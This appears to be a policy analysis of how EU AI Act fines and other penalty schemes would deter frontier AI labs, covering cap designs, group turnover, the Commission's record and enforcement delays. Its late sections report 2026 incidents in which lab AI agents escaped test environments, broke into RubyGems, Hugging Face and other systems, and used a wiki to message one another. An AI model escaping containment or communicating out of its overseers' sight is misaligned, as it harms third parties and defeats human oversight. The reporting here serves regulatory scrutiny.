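Lawmakers and scholars have tried or proposed several alternatives. Anthropic is a convenient example for comparing them. It had turnover of $4.585 billion in 2025, is valued at $1.5 trillion and has current sales of $184 million a day. The comparison also assumes that the compute to train one model costs $1 billion.

| Basis of the fine | Maximum for Anthropic | Equivalent in current sales |
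|---|---|---|
| AI Act: 3% of turnover, decision in 2026 | $138 million | 18 hours |
| California's SB 53: fixed sum | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended: fixed sum | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed): share of training cost | $100 million, then $300 million for later violations | 13 hours, then 39 hours |
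| Equity fine: new shares worth 1% of the company | $15 billion | 81 days |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with broadly similar duties. The legislature first passed a version with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendments cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

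Fixed sums are predictable and avoid disputes over accounts. The main objection is that they do not grow with the company. A $1 million penalty may roughly equal what a lab saves by skipping an evaluation, so it deters only if the lab is almost certain to pay. It is far smaller than the value of an earlier release. Under SB 53, the attorney general could seek penalties for separate violations, but it would take 138 violations at $1 million each to equal Anthropic's 2026 cap under the AI Act. SB 53 also depends on turnover, because it defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its penalties therefore do not reach labs with almost no revenue.

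SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have based fines on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For breaches that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The bill valued the computing power at average cloud prices, which limited the scope for creative accounting. This basis can produce a large fine even for a young lab, because a company has to pay for training before it can sell anything. A lab with no turnover that had spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model would face a maximum of $100 million, several times the AI Act's €15 million.

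Training cost is a poor measure of both danger and gain. A lab that finds a cheaper way to train an equally capable model would cut its maximum fine without making the model any safer. A company could also build a dangerous model cheaply by modifying an existing one, and lawyers would then dispute whose training costs count. And by the time a lab decides whether to release a model, it has already spent the money on training, so the amount is little guide to what a month's delay would cost.

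*"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* (Coffee, 1981) proposed that companies pay fines in shares, so that the fine draws on the company's value rather than its cash. When an offence is hard to detect, the fine needed to deter it can exceed the cash the company has, a problem Coffee called the deterrence trap. Under his proposal, the company would issue new shares with a market value equal to that fine to a public fund for victims, which could then sell them.

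Suppose Anthropic has about 18 billion shares worth $83 each, counting those that employees and others are due to receive. It would issue about 182 million new shares to give the fund 1% of the enlarged company. No money leaves the business, so the company is worth as much as before, but each share is now worth about 1% less, or $82.17. The fund's holding is worth $15 billion, and the existing shareholders bear the cost. The fund would need about 0.03% of the company to remove a gain of $500 million when payment is certain.

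For AI labs, an equity fine has a clear advantage over one based on turnover. If a lab releases a model early to raise its valuation, an equity fine takes back part of that valuation, even if the lab has no sales. It also leaves the lab with the cash it needs to pay staff and keep its systems secure. Coffee expected equity fines to deter managers because their own shares and options would lose value, and because a large block of shares in outside hands could help someone take over the company. The threat of a takeover would not deter managers at Anthropic, where the founders have more votes than all the public shareholders combined.

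Equity fines and cash fines both punish innocent shareholders, since a cash fine comes out of the company they own, so this common objection to equity fines applies equally to cash fines. The main objection here is legal. Article 101 lets the Commission impose fines in money, and the Commission has no evident way to make a Delaware corporation issue shares. New legislation might try to provide one, perhaps as a condition of selling in the EU, but American courts and politicians would surely resist it.

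Until the fund sold its shares, there would also be a conflict of interest, because a public body would profit from the success of a company that public authorities were supposed to restrain. A quick sale would limit this problem, but the size of the penalty would then depend heavily on when the shares were sold. Anthropic's valuation went from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion and back between October and its first day of trading in November, so the same 1% holding would have been worth between $15 billion and $20 billion.

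## Large corporate groups that can absorb fines

Google's Gemini models compete directly with Anthropic's Claude, but Google's parent, Alphabet, had about 88 times Anthropic's turnover in 2025. A fine of three per cent of turnover would be about $138 million for Anthropic and $12 billion for Alphabet, which could pay it out of a few weeks' profit. But the Commission may be able to count only the sales of the company that provides the model, not those of the whole group.

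### Whose turnover counts

The case for counting only the provider's own sales rests on the wording of the Act. Article 101, in the European Commission's text, caps fines at 3% of "their" turnover, meaning the providers'. The Act defines a provider as a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body. Each company in a group is a separate legal person, so on this reading a parent's sales don't count unless the parent is the provider.

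Article 99, which covers fines for AI systems rather than models, is worded differently from Article 101. Its percentage applies "if the offender is an undertaking", as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. In competition law, this word means an economic operator regardless of its ownership or legal form, according to Araujo Boyd (2023) in *The notion of undertaking in EU competition law*. A parent and the subsidiaries it controls usually form one undertaking. Lawmakers could have used the same word in Article 101 if they wanted group turnover to apply there too.

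The 2026 amendments make the narrow reading a little stronger. Article 75, as published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, now covers systems from "providers forming part of the same undertaking as that provider". That phrase makes little sense if "provider" already means the whole undertaking. Courts also tend to read penalty provisions narrowly, because companies should be able to tell in advance what they risk.

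The best argument for counting the whole group is that the Commission has already done something very similar. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, which also refers to a "provider". According to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, the Commission decided that a provider can be several legal entities that form a single economic unit, and can include a controlling shareholder. It addressed the decision to X's European company, two holding companies above it and Elon Musk personally.

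The Commission borrowed this approach from competition cases. *One undertaking multiple entities*, a thesis on the liability of corporate groups, describes the Akzo Nobel presumption, under which a parent that owns nearly all of a subsidiary's shares is presumed to have decisive influence over it. The Commission can then hold the parent jointly liable.

The purpose of the fines is also an argument for counting group turnover. Article 101 requires fines to be dissuasive, but on the narrow reading a group could make its fines trivial by moving its models into a subsidiary with almost no sales. The subsidiary would face a maximum fine of €15 million while the rest of the group earned money from the models. *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, describes the cap as 3% of group turnover without discussing the narrow reading.

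The Commission will probably count the whole group's turnover, because it already read "provider" that way in its decision against X. It is much less certain that the courts will agree. X's side has challenged the decision, and a summary of one action on EUR-Lex includes the plea that the single-entity doctrine doesn't apply to the Digital Services Act at all. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department has applied to support X in court. If X wins on this point, companies will cite the judgment to argue against using group turnover under the AI Act. Even if it loses, they can point to the contrast with Article 99. The European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 don't settle the matter, because they don't define turnover.

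If Google LLC is the provider of Gemini, the cap is very large whether it is based on the provider's turnover or the whole group's, because Google LLC, the main operating company, makes most of Alphabet's sales. If the provider were instead Google DeepMind's British company, which does much of the research, a cap based on the provider's turnover alone would be roughly £46 million, or 3% of its 2023 turnover of about £1.5 billion. Most of that turnover came from payments by the rest of the group.

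The difference is larger for xAI. Its own sales were reportedly about $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, which suggests less than €500 million for the year and therefore a cap of €15 million. SpaceX, its parent since early 2026, had sales of roughly $15 billion to $19 billion in 2025, depending on whether the figure includes the businesses that came with xAI. That gives a cap of $450 million to $570 million, around thirty times as much. However, in YKK, a 2014 competition case, the Court of Justice held that a new parent's turnover does not raise the cap for the period before it bought the subsidiary.

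Group turnover also leaves out companies that a group only partly owns. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. A stake of that size doesn't trigger the Akzo Nobel presumption, so the Commission would have to prove that Microsoft has decisive influence over OpenAI before it could add Microsoft's sales to OpenAI's. A large group can thus benefit from a frontier lab's work without its own turnover counting towards the lab's fine.

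The narrow reading would not protect groups from fines over their AI products. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office also supervises AI systems, such as chatbots, that a group builds on its own models. Under Article 75c, fines for these systems follow Article 99, which refers to undertakings. But the systemic-risk duties apply to models, so a group that failed to test a dangerous model could still argue that only the provider's sales count.

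### What 3% means for the largest groups

The table below assumes that the Commission can count the whole group's turnover. The figures come from the companies' annual results. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, and its cap for a decision at the end of 2026 would be higher than the one shown because its sales have grown since.

| | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
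| Financial year | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | to June 2025 |
| Turnover | $403 billion | $717 billion | $201 billion | $282 billion |
| Fine cap | $12.1 billion | $21.5 billion | $6.0 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Net profit | $132 billion | $78 billion | $60 billion | $102 billion |
| Cap as a share of profit | 9% | 28% | 10% | 8% |
| Capital spending | $91 billion | $131 billion | $72 billion | $88 billion |
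| Cap as a share of capital spending | 13% | 16% | 8% | 10% |

Most of the capital spending is on data centres and their chips, although Amazon's also includes warehouses. Alphabet's maximum fine equals about seven weeks of this spending, or 33 days of profit. Amazon's would equal more than three months of profit, because it sells many goods at a thin margin. Amazon's maximum fine is nearly twice Alphabet's, even though Alphabet is more profitable and has stronger models.

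Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, the maximum fine has an expected cost of about $1.6 billion for Alphabet, far more than the company could plausibly save by skipping an evaluation or not writing a document.

The cap on fines looks smaller when compared with the business that the models protect. Google took in about $225 billion from search and related advertising in 2025, and chatbots clearly threaten those sales. If releasing a model late cost Google 1% of that revenue for a year, it would lose more than $2 billion. So a large group has a much higher cap than a standalone lab, but it may also have more to gain from a breach, because AI affects how much its older products earn.

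### The fines the Commission has imposed

The analysis above assumes the maximum fine, but the Commission rarely imposes one close to it. The table compares recent fines on technology companies with their turnover in the financial year before the decision. The Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat their rivals and business users, allows fines of up to 10% of turnover for a first breach, as does competition law.

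| Fine | Amount | Legal maximum | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, advertising technology (competition law, September 2025) | €2.95 billion | 10% | 1.0% |
| Google, search results (Digital Markets Act, July 2026) | €460 million | 10% | 0.13% |
| Google, app store (Digital Markets Act, July 2026) | €430 million | 10% | 0.12% |
| Apple, app store (Digital Markets Act, April 2025) | €500 million | 10% | 0.15% |
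| Meta, personal data (Digital Markets Act, April 2025) | €200 million | 10% | 0.14% |
| X, three breaches (Digital Services Act, December 2025) | €120 million | 6% | about 5% of X's own sales |

The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) confirms the two fines on Google that month. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) describes the combined penalty as the largest on a single company under the Digital Markets Act.

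All four fines under the Digital Markets Act are between 0.12% and 0.15% of turnover, little more than one-hundredth of the maximum. If the Commission fined Alphabet at the same percentages under the AI Act, the fine would be about $480 million to $600 million. The hypothetical developer in the worked example, with a turnover of $20 billion, would pay $600 million if fined the maximum. Alphabet, with twenty times the turnover, would therefore face an expected cost no higher than that developer's, which is about $79 million.

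The fine on X is harder to interpret. X is a private company, and the 5% figure uses 2024 sales of about $2.7 billion, a number that reportedly came from its bankers. Yet Euronews (2025) describes the fine as well below the 6% maximum. Both descriptions can be right only if the maximum is based on more than X's own sales, since €120 million would be the maximum for a company with just €2 billion in sales.

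The Commission seems to have set a separate amount for each of X's breaches. Euronews breaks the fine down into €45 million for the misleading blue checkmarks, €40 million for denying data to researchers and €35 million for the inadequate register of advertisements. According to Eunews (2025), the Commission said it had based the amount on the seriousness and duration of the breaches, not on total turnover.

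Article 101 uses very similar factors. If the Commission sets AI providers' fines in the same way, turnover will matter only as an upper limit, and a group with $400 billion in sales could pay about as much as a lab with $5 billion. A turnover-based cap would then lose most of its advantage. The regular pattern in the four Digital Markets Act fines suggests that the Commission sometimes scales fines to the company, so it is hard to predict how it will set them under the AI Act.

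These were also the first fines under two new laws, and an authority may reasonably start low while companies are still learning what it expects. The AI Act is even newer, so a group deciding what to do in 2026 or 2027 would have good reason to expect a fine closer to 0.15% of turnover than 3%.

### What the companies did next

The Commission found that Apple prevented app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and gave it 60 days to stop. On the last day of that period, in June 2025, Apple published new terms for the EU that loosened the restrictions and introduced new fees. It then challenged the decision in court.

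By then, the €500 million fine could no longer influence Apple's choice, because Apple owed the money whether or not it changed its terms. Only the periodic penalty for disobeying the order, which can reach 5% of average daily turnover, still depended on Apple's conduct. For Apple, the maximum was about $54 million a day, so eleven days of defiance at that rate would have cost more than the fine.

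Meta's case also illustrates how the order works. The fine covered March to November 2024, when Meta made users choose between paying a subscription and accepting fully personalised advertising. Meta modified the choice that November, before the Commission fined it, but the Commission continued to question whether the new version complied. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer users a further option from January 2026. Meta also appealed against the fine. The sequence suggests that Meta made concessions gradually under supervision and the threat of daily penalties.

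The European Commission said that before it fined Google in July 2026, the company had started testing a different presentation of its own shopping, hotel and flight services and had introduced new terms for app developers. The Commission called these changes substantial or good progress, but ordered Google to end the breaches fully within 60 days. Google has also proposed ways to apply the decision to its AI-generated search answers.

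The Commission had opened that investigation in March 2024 and issued preliminary findings a year later, so Google was expecting both a fine and an order when it made these changes. Outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. At 5% of average daily turnover, though, the penalty for disobeying the order would be about $55 million a day and would exceed the €890 million fine in less than three weeks.

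Google said it would appeal the advertising-technology fine. In November 2025 it offered to change its products but rejected a break-up of the business, which the Commission had suggested might be necessary. A break-up would have changed the structure that makes the business profitable.

X also contested its fine. The order gave it 60 working days to explain what it would do about the checkmarks and 90 to deal with the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The case has since become a diplomatic dispute, and after the 2026 Google fine President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

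Google's history is the best evidence that even a large fine may not prevent similar conduct. In 2017 the Commission fined it €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The fine was about 3% of Alphabet's turnover in the previous year, which is also the percentage at which the AI Act caps fines. Google then let rival comparison sites bid for space in its shopping results. Nine years after the fine, the Commission found that Google was again favouring its own services, in shopping and several other kinds of search.

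A year after the shopping decision, the Commission fined Google €4.343 billion, roughly 4.5% of the previous year's turnover, for restrictions it imposed on makers of Android phones. The courts later reduced the amount to €4.125 billion. Google responded to the fine by changing its contracts with phone makers in Europe and offering users a choice of search engine, but it contested the fine until July 2026.

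The comparison between 2017 and 2026 is limited because the Digital Markets Act imposes wider duties than the competition rules that applied in 2017, so Google could follow the first decision and still break the newer law. But the Commission took recurrence into account when it set the 2026 fines, which suggests that it too saw a pattern. If losing 3% of annual turnover had deterred Google's managers, they would probably have been more careful about search results afterwards.

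These cases include only companies that the Commission fined, for which deterrence had already failed, so they can't show how well fines deter in general. A company that complied because it feared a fine would not appear in the table. Christoph argues that platforms began to take the Digital Services Act more seriously when they saw the Commission request information and publish preliminary findings, even though none of the early cases led to a fine within a year. He offers no measurements, but his claim fits Google's behaviour before the 2026 decision. If he is right, an investigation can change conduct long before any company pays a fine.

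### Fines as a cost of doing business

A company that can easily afford to lose $1 billion would still rather keep it. Alphabet should be just as unwilling as a poorer company to pay $1 billion for something worth $500 million. Critics often say that large technology companies treat fines as a cost of doing business, but this argument is weak if it means only that the companies are rich.

The argument that large groups can absorb fines is much stronger as a claim about what the company gains from the breach. The company earns money from the breach every year, while it pays the fine once, years later and at a small fraction of the legal maximum. It can set money aside as the case proceeds, so it is prepared for the payment. The executives who made the decision may have left or been promoted by then. On this view, the company treats the expected fine like a licence fee and judges it worth paying.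 An order to stop may eventually end the conduct, but the company keeps what it earned in the meantime, along with any lead over its rivals.

Facebook's 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission is the usual example. The company, now called Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to resolve allegations that it had violated a 2012 order about users' privacy. This was about 9% of its 2018 turnover, or three times the percentage the AI Act allows. Its shares rose when news of the settlement broke. Turnover grew by 27% in 2019 to nearly $71 billion, so the payment equaled about 26 days of sales.

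The settlement also included an order requiring a privacy committee on Facebook's board and regular certifications from the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company was complying. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought it would not change the company's incentives or business model. In 2023 the agency alleged that Meta had breached the new order too, which Meta disputed. If the agency was right, a payment three times the AI Act's cap and close supervision did not secure lasting compliance.

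Facebook's settlement shows that a fine well above 3% of turnover can leave a profitable business model in place. The company's growth doesn't prove that the settlement had no effect. Facebook would probably have grown anyway, and nobody knows how it would have treated users' data without the settlement. The rise in its share price is also weak evidence, since investors had expected a large payment for months and may have been relieved that the terms were no worse.

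A company that tolerates one fine of 0.15% of turnover may not tolerate a series of increasing fines. Under the Digital Markets Act, the maximum fine doubles to 20% of turnover for a similar breach within eight years, and the Commission can impose structural measures on a company that systematically breaks the rules.

The AI Act gives this reply less support. Article 101 sets the same maximum percentage for repeat breaches as for first ones. It also omits previous infringements from the factors that the Commission must consider, whereas Freshfields lists them among the factors for AI systems. The Commission could probably treat repetition as a sign of gravity. First fines are likely to be far below the 3% cap, so it would have plenty of room to increase later ones, but a company could still expect its early fines to be small.

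The maximum fine of $12 billion would take 9% of Alphabet's annual profit, enough for the company to notice and for shareholders to ask why it had taken the risk. But to impose it, the Commission would have to go at least twenty times higher, relative to turnover, than it has under the Digital Markets Act. It would also meet resistance from business lobbies such as the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber's report *Arbitrary and Abusive* argues that where a law is ambiguous, companies cannot be sure how to comply and fines risk being arbitrarily high. That objection has some force against the duty to mitigate systemic risk, which is loosely defined.

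The most promising reply is that fines affect managers more than shareholders. Shareholders may not react to a $600 million fine because they compare it with the value of the whole company, but a manager compares it with a department's budget or a bonus, and may spend months answering investigators and explaining to the board what went wrong. Legal staff whose job is to prevent fines also have their own reasons to object to a risky launch, even if the company would profit from it. These pressures would make fines more effective than their size alone suggests, though how much depends on the company's internal politics, which outsiders rarely see.

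Meta's refusal to sign the code of practice is a small piece of evidence on the other side. Signing offers some protection, because the Commission must take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta had more to protect than any standalone lab, since its maximum fine was about $6 billion. It cited legal uncertainty, but its managers evidently did not think the prospect of a smaller fine was worth the commitments. Microsoft signed, as Soares reports, and X signed only the safety and security chapter.

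### Whether the AI unit feels a fine the parent pays

In a large group, the people who decide when to release a model may not run the company that pays the fine, as they do in a standalone lab. The head of an AI unit is accountable for how good its models are and whether they keep up with rivals. If the parent pays the fine from its general funds, the unit's budget and bonuses may be unaffected, which gives the unit less reason to delay a release.

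Alphabet, for example, records the development costs of its general AI models centrally, in the same unallocated category as certain fines and settlements, rather than charging them to its business segments. An AI Act fine could therefore be recorded without reducing any segment's reported profit. Managers may assign the cost to a segment in separate internal accounts, but the AI Act does not require them to.

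The parent can correct this by deducting the fine from the unit's budget, tying the unit's bonuses to compliance, or giving its lawyers a veto over launches. Whether it does depends on how the fine compares with what the group gains from the unit's speed. A fine of $600 million is less than 1% of Alphabet's capital spending for 2025. If the group believes that its future depends on AI, it would have little reason to slow the AI unit down to save that much.

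A large group has some advantages over a lab. Its other businesses bring in revenue, so a delayed model doesn't threaten its survival. Google and Meta also have years of experience with the Commission and large compliance departments that can review a launch beforehand. The officials in Brussels who supervise their models also supervise their other products, and if a group gains a reputation for defying one law, those officials may be less patient with it when enforcing the others.

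These overlapping laws can also increase the total fine. An AI system that is part of a very large platform, such as Instagram or X, may fall under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which has a higher cap. Under a recital to the 2026 amendments, authorities should take into account fines already imposed on the same provider for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate. The group could therefore pay more than the AI Act's 3% maximum, though the Commission can't simply add the two maximums together.

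The decision against X reaches the people in charge more directly. The Commission named Musk as well as his companies, which made the controlling shareholder answerable for the fine. If the courts accept this, the Commission could do the same under the AI Act and address a fine over xAI's models to Musk, who decides when they are released. A fine of €120 million would hardly trouble him, however, because he can afford it far more easily than most companies can. The same reasoning might extend to the founders of Alphabet and Meta, who control most of the votes at those companies. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder, so a fine would still fall on the company alone.

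## The chance of being fined, and how long it takes

The worked example assumed that a breach had a 20% chance of leading to a fine, and that the company would pay it three years later. The Commission has not yet announced a fine under Article 101, so the best evidence comes from its procedure, its record under other laws and its response to a series of accidents at AI labs in 2026.

### The steps of a case

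A case normally begins with a request for information. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by law firms, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect or incomplete answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt a test by sending the office a formal alert.

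Under the European Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026, the testers can ask for the model's source code, its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests, after checking whether they have had contracts with the provider in the past year.

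All of this can happen before the Commission formally opens proceedings for a fine. After it opens them and sends its preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask for an extension. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts may read the Commission's file, and anyone whose business secrets are in it may object to their disclosure. The Commission then decides, and the provider can appeal.

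The AI Act sets deadlines for the provider but none for the Commission's decision. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission must try to decide within 12 months of opening a case. Under the AI Act, it is bound only by a limitation period of five years from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Every request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a company broke a rule on a single day in September 2026 and the Commission asked about it that November, the Commission could fine it until November 2031. Further requests could extend that to September 2036. Because the period is so long, a company gains little by stalling, but officials also have little pressure to decide quickly.

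A case can also end without a fine if the provider offers commitments and the Commission makes them binding, though the Commission can reopen the case if the provider breaks them. Closing a case this way is attractive to a busy authority. A company considering a breach may therefore only have to promise to stop if it is caught.

### How long the Commission usually takes

The table shows how long the Commission took in earlier technology cases, based on the dates it announced for each step.

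| Case | Law | Opening to preliminary findings | Opening to fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, app store | Digital Markets Act | 3 months | 13 months |
| Meta, personal data | Digital Markets Act | 3 months | 13 months |
| X, three breaches | Digital Services Act | 7 months | 24 months |
| Google, search and app store | Digital Markets Act | 12 months | 28 months |
| Google, Android | Competition law | 12 months | 39 months |
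| Google, advertising technology | Competition law | 24 months | 50 months |
| Google, shopping | Competition law | 52 months | 79 months |

The first four cases are the closest comparison, because the Commission was enforcing new laws under which it directly supervises a few large companies. They took 13 to 28 months. If the Commission opened a case in January 2027 about a July 2026 breach and took as long, it would impose a fine between February 2028 and May 2029, roughly one and a half to three years after the breach.

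AI cases could well take longer than Apple's, where much of the evidence was in the contract terms Apple gave developers. To prove that a lab did too little about a risk, the Commission would have to establish what the lab knew, what its model could do and what the state of the art was at the time. The lab may have retired the model before the Commission reaches a decision.

Appeals take much longer. Google contested its shopping fine for seven years and its Android fine for eight. A company that appeals can usually either pay provisionally or give a bank guarantee. With a guarantee, it keeps the money during the appeal and owes interest if it loses. If the interest is 4% a year and the company could earn 15% by investing in its own growth, a seven-year appeal would halve the present value of the fine. In the worked example, the value of the $600 million fine at the time the company decides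 whether to comply would fall from $395 million to about $195 million, and the expected cost would fall from $79 million to $39 million. A company that can earn only slightly more than the interest rate on its money gains very little by delaying payment.

### The accidents of 2026

The first test of the Commission's new powers involves AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. During 2026, agents at several labs left the environments where their developers were training or testing them and entered other organisations' systems.

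In May, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that the site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said the agents had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that in the spring, OpenAI agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote some 18,000 posts on it, partly to pass messages to one another. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

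Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar case involving three companies in September.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before disclosing them publicly in July. On 31 July, two days before the fining power took effect, Commission officials said they were waiting for more information and would decide whether to follow up formally, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

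The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

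Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The other, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the security topics included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She also cites a Euronews report, which she could not verify, that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient.

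In November the Commission sent both labs further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the labs had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that requests for information always come first but that the Commission could also open investigations.

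As of early December 2026, four months after gaining its powers, the Commission was still at the first step of the procedure. It had not announced a fine or the formal opening of proceedings against either lab.

### How the AI Office learns of a breach

According to Soares, the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. These two most relevant teams had 72 people in total, little more than two for each company that received a request in August. They also supervise chatbots and other AI systems. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes these posts as already filled, but Soares' account of the budget procedure is more specific.

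A staff of this size can check whether a company has published a document, but it cannot follow what happens inside the labs, most of which are in California. It depends heavily on the labs' own reports for that, and these have been incomplete. A Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI did file a report on the German wiki, but the Commission would not say when. The date matters because the Act does not allow undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it in September.

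Virkkunen acknowledged in Lisbon that the Commission receives incident reports but has no overall picture, and that it has learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. If so, even an honest lab would leave some incidents unreported.

The reporting duty is also vague. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. The code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category neatly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report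 the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. OpenAI said in September that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

The Commission has also opened a complaint tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and businesses that build on a model have a legal right to complain about its provider. These businesses are well placed to notice missing documentation, but they see only the finished model and may not want to antagonise a supplier. A lab's employees know much more. An engineer could tell the AI Office that the lab had weakened an evaluation to meet a launch date, which an outsider would be unlikely to discover. But most employees of American labs work outside the EU, where its whistleblower protections may not help them much.

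Outsiders may notice when AI agents enter other systems, as researchers did with the wiki. But if a developer tests a model superficially and no accident follows, there is no victim to complain.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Even when the Commission knows about an incident, it may be unable to fine the company. The agents escaped during training and testing, and the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it is on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

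The Commission believes the Act applies. It told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its spokesman Thomas Regnier made a narrower claim to the news agency AFP, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). He said the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, for example through cyberattacks.

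Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They complained in September that the Act does not apply to research, development or testing, and that this leaves people and businesses in Europe exposed to dangerous experiments. Benifei's view deserves some weight because he helped write the law, but he also wants new legislation, and a gap in the existing law helps him argue for it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market.

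The Act's wording partly supports each side. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, which would make little sense if development were wholly exempt. But its duties fall only on providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. The exception for real-world testing doesn't clearly help the Commission either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data, whereas these agents were supposed to stay inside a closed environment.

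The answer may depend on whether the lab was already selling the model in the EU when it ran the test. If it was, the exclusion for activity before release should not apply. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) lists Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model as the models involved. The Commission would have its strongest case over a model that was on the EU market at the time, and its weakest over one that Anthropic never meant to sell.

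Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and only if the Commission takes a decision and a company appeals. Until then, a lab can reasonably expect a good defence against a fine for an accident in testing. This is unfortunate, because some of the most dangerous models may spend months inside a lab before anyone can buy them.

### Other reasons a breach may go unpunished

Article 101 allows fines only for intent or negligence. No lab meant its agents to break into another company, so the Commission would have to prove negligence. Gori asks whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be a sufficient defence, or whether regulators should examine what the provider did to prevent it. Under Article 101, they would have to examine this. Negligence is hard to prove for the first accident of a new kind, because a careful lab might not have foreseen it either, but each further accident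 weakens that defence. Legal uncertainty is a less reliable excuse. In Schenker, a 2013 competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company could be fined even though its lawyers had told it that its conduct was legal.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can expect some credit for signing the code of practice. The Commission also promised that, during the code's first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. But signing can also make a breach easier to prove. Signatories have promised to report serious incidents and reassess risks after them. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests in Soares' article that regulators check whether they have done so. A company that ignored its promise would struggle to claim it had taken proper care.

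The RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents happened before 2 August 2026, the date the Commission gained the power to impose fines. EU law forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the conduct, so the labs could argue that they cannot be fined for the break-ins themselves. It would be easier to fine a lab for failing to report the incidents or fix their cause if that failure continued after that date.

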